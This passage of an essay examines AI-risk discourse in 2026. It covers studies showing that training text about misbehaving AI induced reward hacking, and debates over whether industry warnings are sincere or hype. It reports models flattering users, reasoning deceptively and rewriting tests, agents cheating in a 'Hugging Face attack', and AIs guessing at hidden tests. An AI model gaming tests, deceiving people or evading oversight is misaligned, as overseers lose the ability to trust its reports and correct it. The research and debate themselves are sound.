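A story about AI can also come true without persuading any officials, because AI companies train their models on text from the internet. *AI 2027* itself mentions this possibility. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of author, and developers then train it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. If most of the text about AIs in its training data describes them as treacherous, that character may become treacherous too.

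In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of documents about Claude, the company's model. One described Claude as prone to "reward hacking", or getting a high score by cheating, and the other said that it never did this. Neither contained examples of cheating to copy. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally rewrote the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the most serious behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

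A year later Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AIs behaving well or badly. They then described situations to the models and had them choose between a good and a bad action. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made bad choices more common. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, cutting the rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

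These experiments show that training a model on text about AI can change how it behaves, but not that *AI 2027* has made any model worse. The researchers wrote documents for the experiments and used them in large amounts, whereas one scenario is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. The models in the second experiment were also small by current standards, and they were tested on choosing answers to questions, which is different from carrying out a plan. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded some of the agents' cheating, which explains a good deal of their behavior without any influence from fiction.

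If the effect turns out to matter, people needn't stop writing about takeover, because developers choose the training data. They can leave takeover stories out or add accounts of AIs behaving well, and the second experiment suggests that adding such accounts works. Leaving things out may be less reliable with a clever model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain removes mentions of its trick tests from the training data, but the AIs guess that the tests exist.

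### Do such futures narrow the choices?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that pictures of the future can limit which policies seem possible. They compare three groups. People who fear extinction favour central control, accelerationists, who want faster progress, reject regulation, and some critics of present harms think those harms are too deeply rooted for reform to work. In their view, all three groups treat the path of technology as largely fixed, which pushes the debate towards extremes and away from practical, adjustable rules.

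In *AI 2027*, the committee's main choice by October 2027 is whether to race or slow down. The alternatives, a last-minute treaty or an attack on China's data centres, look desperate. The writers warn that they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, but a reader who remembers only the plot will remember two options.

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied one manifesto for each group, so they can show what the texts leave out but not what happened in government. They say only that the narratives have the potential to affect policy. The American policy debate of 2026 doesn't look very narrow. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members at a House roundtable in April discussed chatbots that handle government data, fake pornography and the destruction of humanity. At the Senate hearing in September, Josh Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage as other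 manufacturers do, and Chris Painter, the president of METR, wanted them to publish more about their models and incidents. The White House preferred voluntary promises, which Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable. According to the argument, these stories crowd out practical rules such as liability and disclosure, but lawmakers discussed both at this hearing, which was on "rogue AI" and included *AI 2027*'s lead writer as a witness.

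Far fewer proposals are likely to become law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people close to the negotiations thought only one safety bill had any chance of passing before 2027. The Senate majority leader's support is enough to explain that bill's advantage. The narrowing claim holds up best on China, because fear of losing the race makes it hard for any American politician to propose that the United States slow down alone.

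## The warnings of autumn 2026 and the charge of hype

Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate was one of many warnings about AI in the autumn of 2026. Some came from employees of the leading AI companies, and some from a chief executive who was about to sell shares in his company to the public. Critics on the left and the right replied that the warnings were advertising, a way to get laws that suited the companies, or a distraction from harm the companies were already doing. These are separate accusations, and each can be checked against what the people who gave the warnings did.

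### From a resignation to a speed limit

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a 38-page essay in January 2026 warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter, which Amodei later linked to. But the subject did not become international news until September.

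On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, both men said current models could not cause extinction. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon, in a personal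 capacity.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

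Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts that OpenAI then announced it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns.

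Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Any such law will probably have to pass a new Congress, with Democrats controlling both houses from January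 (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

### What "criti-hype" means

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was complaining about academics and journalists who accept a start-up's claim that its product will transform the world but describe the transformation as a nightmare. This gives them an important subject and the company free advertising. One of his targets was the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which he thought was too uncritical of what technology companies said about their power to steer people's behaviour.

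A warning is criti-hype in this sense only if it exaggerates what the technology can do. Someone who warned in 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city was advertising the bomb's power without exaggerating it. Anyone who calls a warning about AI criti-hype is therefore making a claim about what AI can do, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The writer Richard Seymour applied the idea to the AI companies in the magazine Jacobin. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his case. He argues that when researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI say their systems may become uncontrollable, they suggest that their employers are making something exceptional. The danger also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a careful company that slowed down would let careless ones get ahead. Seymour denies that a language model has a will that persists over time, and says that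 talk of its "goals" only describes its behaviour. He also accuses OpenAI of overstating its scientific achievements. The company announced that thousands of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But it had built on the work of two mathematicians, and the institute that offers a prize for the solution still considered the problem open.

Seymour's remark about the will is close to John Searle's argument and has the same weakness, since a machine's behaviour can be dangerous whether or not it has a mind. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises many left-wing writers for treating a language model as a mere predictor of words and regarding the question of its abilities as settled. The Navier–Stokes example supports Seymour's case better. If a company has overstated what its agents achieved, people have a reason to discount its unsupported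 claims about how dangerous those agents are.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that whatever executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, and that it came just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it. He criticises interviewers for assuming that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology.

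That complaint is fair, because skill at training models doesn't make someone an expert on how states or armies would respond to a hostile machine. But Prospect, which published Ball's essay, introduced it by claiming that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. Ball's examples don't fit that claim well, since he mentions Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom made his name by selling AI.

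### A panic started by the manufacturers

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) presents a more developed version of the charge. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic. In such a panic, a small incident attracts exaggerated coverage, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society's values, experts propose remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic. Cohen studied the alarm over fights between two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s.

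Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI follows this pattern with two differences. The people raising it are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of the companies that make the product, whereas the warnings about mods didn't come from mods. The threat is an imaginary, all-powerful version of commercial software rather than a marginalised group of people. They argue that this inverted panic makes the product look powerful and valuable, draws attention away from disputes over energy, water and labour, and can justify licensing rules that small competitors can't afford. They say it also encourages people to see AI as too new and strange for ordinary law. They add that "AI" covers so many unrelated technologies that protesters who attack it as a single monster confirm the companies' picture of it.

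The inversion is real, since industries rarely raise such alarms about themselves. But a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, so calling the warnings a moral panic assumes that the danger is small. The makers of a product are also sometimes the first to know its dangers. Physicists who had built the atomic bomb warned the public about nuclear war, and Alberto compares Amodei's dispute with Trump to Robert Oppenheimer's with President Truman. Luccioni and LaCroix give many examples of alarming headlines, but don't measure whether the alarm raised the value of any company.

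### Four explanations

The critics' accusations contain three explanations of the warnings, and the people who issued the warnings offer a fourth, that they mean what they say. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation fully accounted for the warnings.

| Explanation | Who would warn | What it would cost them | Which laws they would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Anyone who has studied the danger, including people with nothing to sell | Things they value, such as money or a lead over rivals | Rules that bind themselves as well as others |
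| Marketing | Sellers of AI, mostly around launches and share sales | Very little | Vague ones that don't reduce sales |
| A bid to shape regulation | Leading companies with large legal departments | Small sacrifices now, in return for protection later | Expensive tests and licences, with protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws |
| Displacement of blame or attention | People under criticism, soon after an incident or a protest | Very little | Rules for future machines, but not for present harms |

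The explanations can be true at the same time, and different ones may be true of different people. For example, Coxon may be sincere even if his former employer's press office isn't.

### Who gave the warnings

O'Connell (2026) recalls in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that he heard the same warnings in San Francisco, London and Oxford more than a decade ago, when hardly anyone had an AI product to sell. He didn't believe them then, so he isn't an advocate vouching for his friends. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Sanders and Casar want to outlaw what the companies hope to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to much the same effect. These people may gain votes, donations or book sales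 from their warnings, but they have no obvious reason to raise Anthropic's share price.

Marketing therefore can't explain where the warnings came from. But a company can benefit from a frightening idea it didn't invent, so marketing could still explain why companies repeat the warnings and why the warnings get so much attention.

Critics often point to the timing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already sent regulators a confidential draft of its share prospectus when the first essay appeared. The second came less than two weeks after the shares went on sale. But Amodei also published a long warning in January, and someone who warns several times a year will often do it near some commercial event. Quartz wrote that even the January essay read like both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

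The employees' statements are harder to explain as advertising. Customers choosing an AI supplier would learn from Hubinger that Anthropic didn't know how to control the machines it was working towards. A believer in criti-hype can answer that even this makes the machines sound powerful, but if praise and self-criticism both count as advertising, it is hard to say what an AI company could publish that wouldn't. Companies can also boast about the same ability without any warning. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI that improves itself. Google then released four Gemini 4 models that autumn.

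### What the warnings cost and what they earned

Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice. He left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees must stay for six months before they own any. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports his comment that he had nothing to gain from boosting the company's valuation. Ten weeks later Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion. Nobody has published the size of his grant, and he did gain an audience, with more than 125 million views of his post. Still, someone who only wanted to promote Anthropic would have stayed another two months to own some of his shares.

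His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, which someone trying to damage the company would probably have left out. His report that colleagues were privately afraid is testimony, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of it in public. His forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 has to be judged by the reasons he gives, since it isn't something he has witnessed.

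The companies' sacrifices are harder to measure. Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. Five weeks later, it presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour. The delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. But Anthropic disclosed it before the November essay, so the essay wasn't the reason for it.

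The purpose of the delay doesn't settle the motive either. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stolen weights could let a terrorist use the model without safeguards, but they could also let a rival use it without paying, so a company that cared only about its property would want to protect them too. OpenAI presumably gave up sales by shelving its release, but a company already facing a lawsuit over one group of agents has a good legal reason not to release another that worries its own staff.

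Meanwhile the companies kept making money. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before its shares went on sale. It has since put the general release of some newer models on hold, however, until it can better detect misuse. It had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei said in October that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. If so, holding back Mythos was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, and it got much less publicity.

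Share prices don't clearly show whether the warnings raise valuations. AI stocks fell in September during the wave of warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. Anthropic's shares dipped below their initial price of $83 in November, then rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh. But Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, which obliged many funds to buy the shares. The rise does suggest that investors weren't worried by a six-week delay. To show that fear raises valuations, someone would have to separate its effect from the simpler explanation that customers pay a lot for the products.

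The warnings may also have given Anthropic influence. In late September, less than three weeks after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with technology companies. Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps. But Trump had rejected the slowdown, so the government listened to Anthropic on the part of its plan that required the least government action.

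### Who would gain from the laws

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case that AI warnings serve a bid for regulation, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's image of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was ruining people's lives. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited because the law closed down their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who honestly fear AI as the Baptists, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from models that anyone can download. He thinks the bootleggers usually get the law they want.

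Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Part of it fits Amodei's proposals. If one company is three months ahead of another and the law makes both wait 90 days after each new model, the leader stays three months ahead. Amodei says openly that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants to impose on everybody. We would expect this both from a company that wanted to hold back its rivals and from one that sincerely wanted a longer wait but feared falling behind if it waited alone.

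Critics from business and the political right think the first reading is correct. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams will let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. A start-up like his wouldn't have to meet rules that cover only the most advanced models, although it might if it tried to build one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside auditors would come from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. That claim is a reason to care who appoints and pays the auditors, but showing that the ties had corrupted an audit would require an example of an auditor going easy on the company.

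Other parts of the proposal fit the regulatory explanation badly. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted the law to protect it would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to prevent lawsuits against companies that followed the federal rules. He also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those limits would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he presents them as necessary for a slowdown to be safe.

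Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. His answer would help show which of his several objections to a pause matters most. If his main objection is that China would carry on, he should accept a pause that included China. If he would still refuse, he is relying on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. That would also be a sincere position, but people who put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent might find it harder to accept.

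Andreessen's argument also implies a prediction that nobody can test yet. The Baptists and the bootleggers still disagree, since Sanders and Casar want a ban and Amodei doesn't, and Congress hasn't passed either plan. Once Congress starts work on a detailed bill, lobbying records could show whether Anthropic still defends state laws and lawsuits when they are likely to cost it money.

### Blame and present harms

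Amodei's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that the warnings weren't meant to shift blame onto the machines. He did describe the agents dramatically, as a fanatical collective, but he also wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. A company trying to shift blame would probably have treated the attack as a freak event. One could say that he was spreading OpenAI's blame across so many companies that none would feel responsible. His support for liability makes that reading less convincing, because a company that wanted to escape blame wouldn't ask to stay exposed to lawsuits.

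The claim about attention fits the timing better. Lennard is right that the September warnings coincided with growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. But they also came about two weeks after the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, which explains their timing equally well. And the opposition didn't fade. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November elections, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily stopped building them. Opposition might have been stronger without the talk of extinction, but so far the public seems able to worry about both, as the participants did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

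The warnings could do a different kind of harm. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, accepts that rogue AI could attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. He complains that repeated, unexplained percentages have left people unable to tell a real catastrophe from the run-up to a share sale. If he is right, the companies' warnings are making it harder for anyone, including people with nothing to sell, to warn the public effectively. He offers no survey showing that trust has fallen, but pollsters could test his claim by showing people the same warning from different speakers.

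### Sincere people in a competitive business

The record supports the view that Coxon and many of the people outside the companies were sincere. The evidence on Amodei is mixed, because a worried executive and an ambitious one would both have done most of what he has done. But even if he and all his staff were completely sincere, their belief could still serve the company.

Amodei describes one way it does so. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He hopes competitors will copy the practice, and he thinks they often do. The same reputation helps Anthropic hire the people it needs to build more powerful models. This is a manifest function in Merton's sense, since Amodei intends and recognises it. It works better if the company's concern is real.

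In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that safety teams staffed by true believers give a company moral cover, and that each company justifies going faster by pointing to a less careful rival. He thinks companies set these beliefs aside when they threaten profits. His example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. The episode shows how little the board could do against the employees and Microsoft. But the dispute wasn't simply about safety, so it can't establish that the staff had never cared about safety.

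Coxon's account of Anthropic is close to O'Sullivan's, except that Coxon doesn't doubt his colleagues' motives. He says they understand the danger and believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. A capable researcher who thinks this way will make the next model more powerful, just as she would if she didn't believe in the danger.
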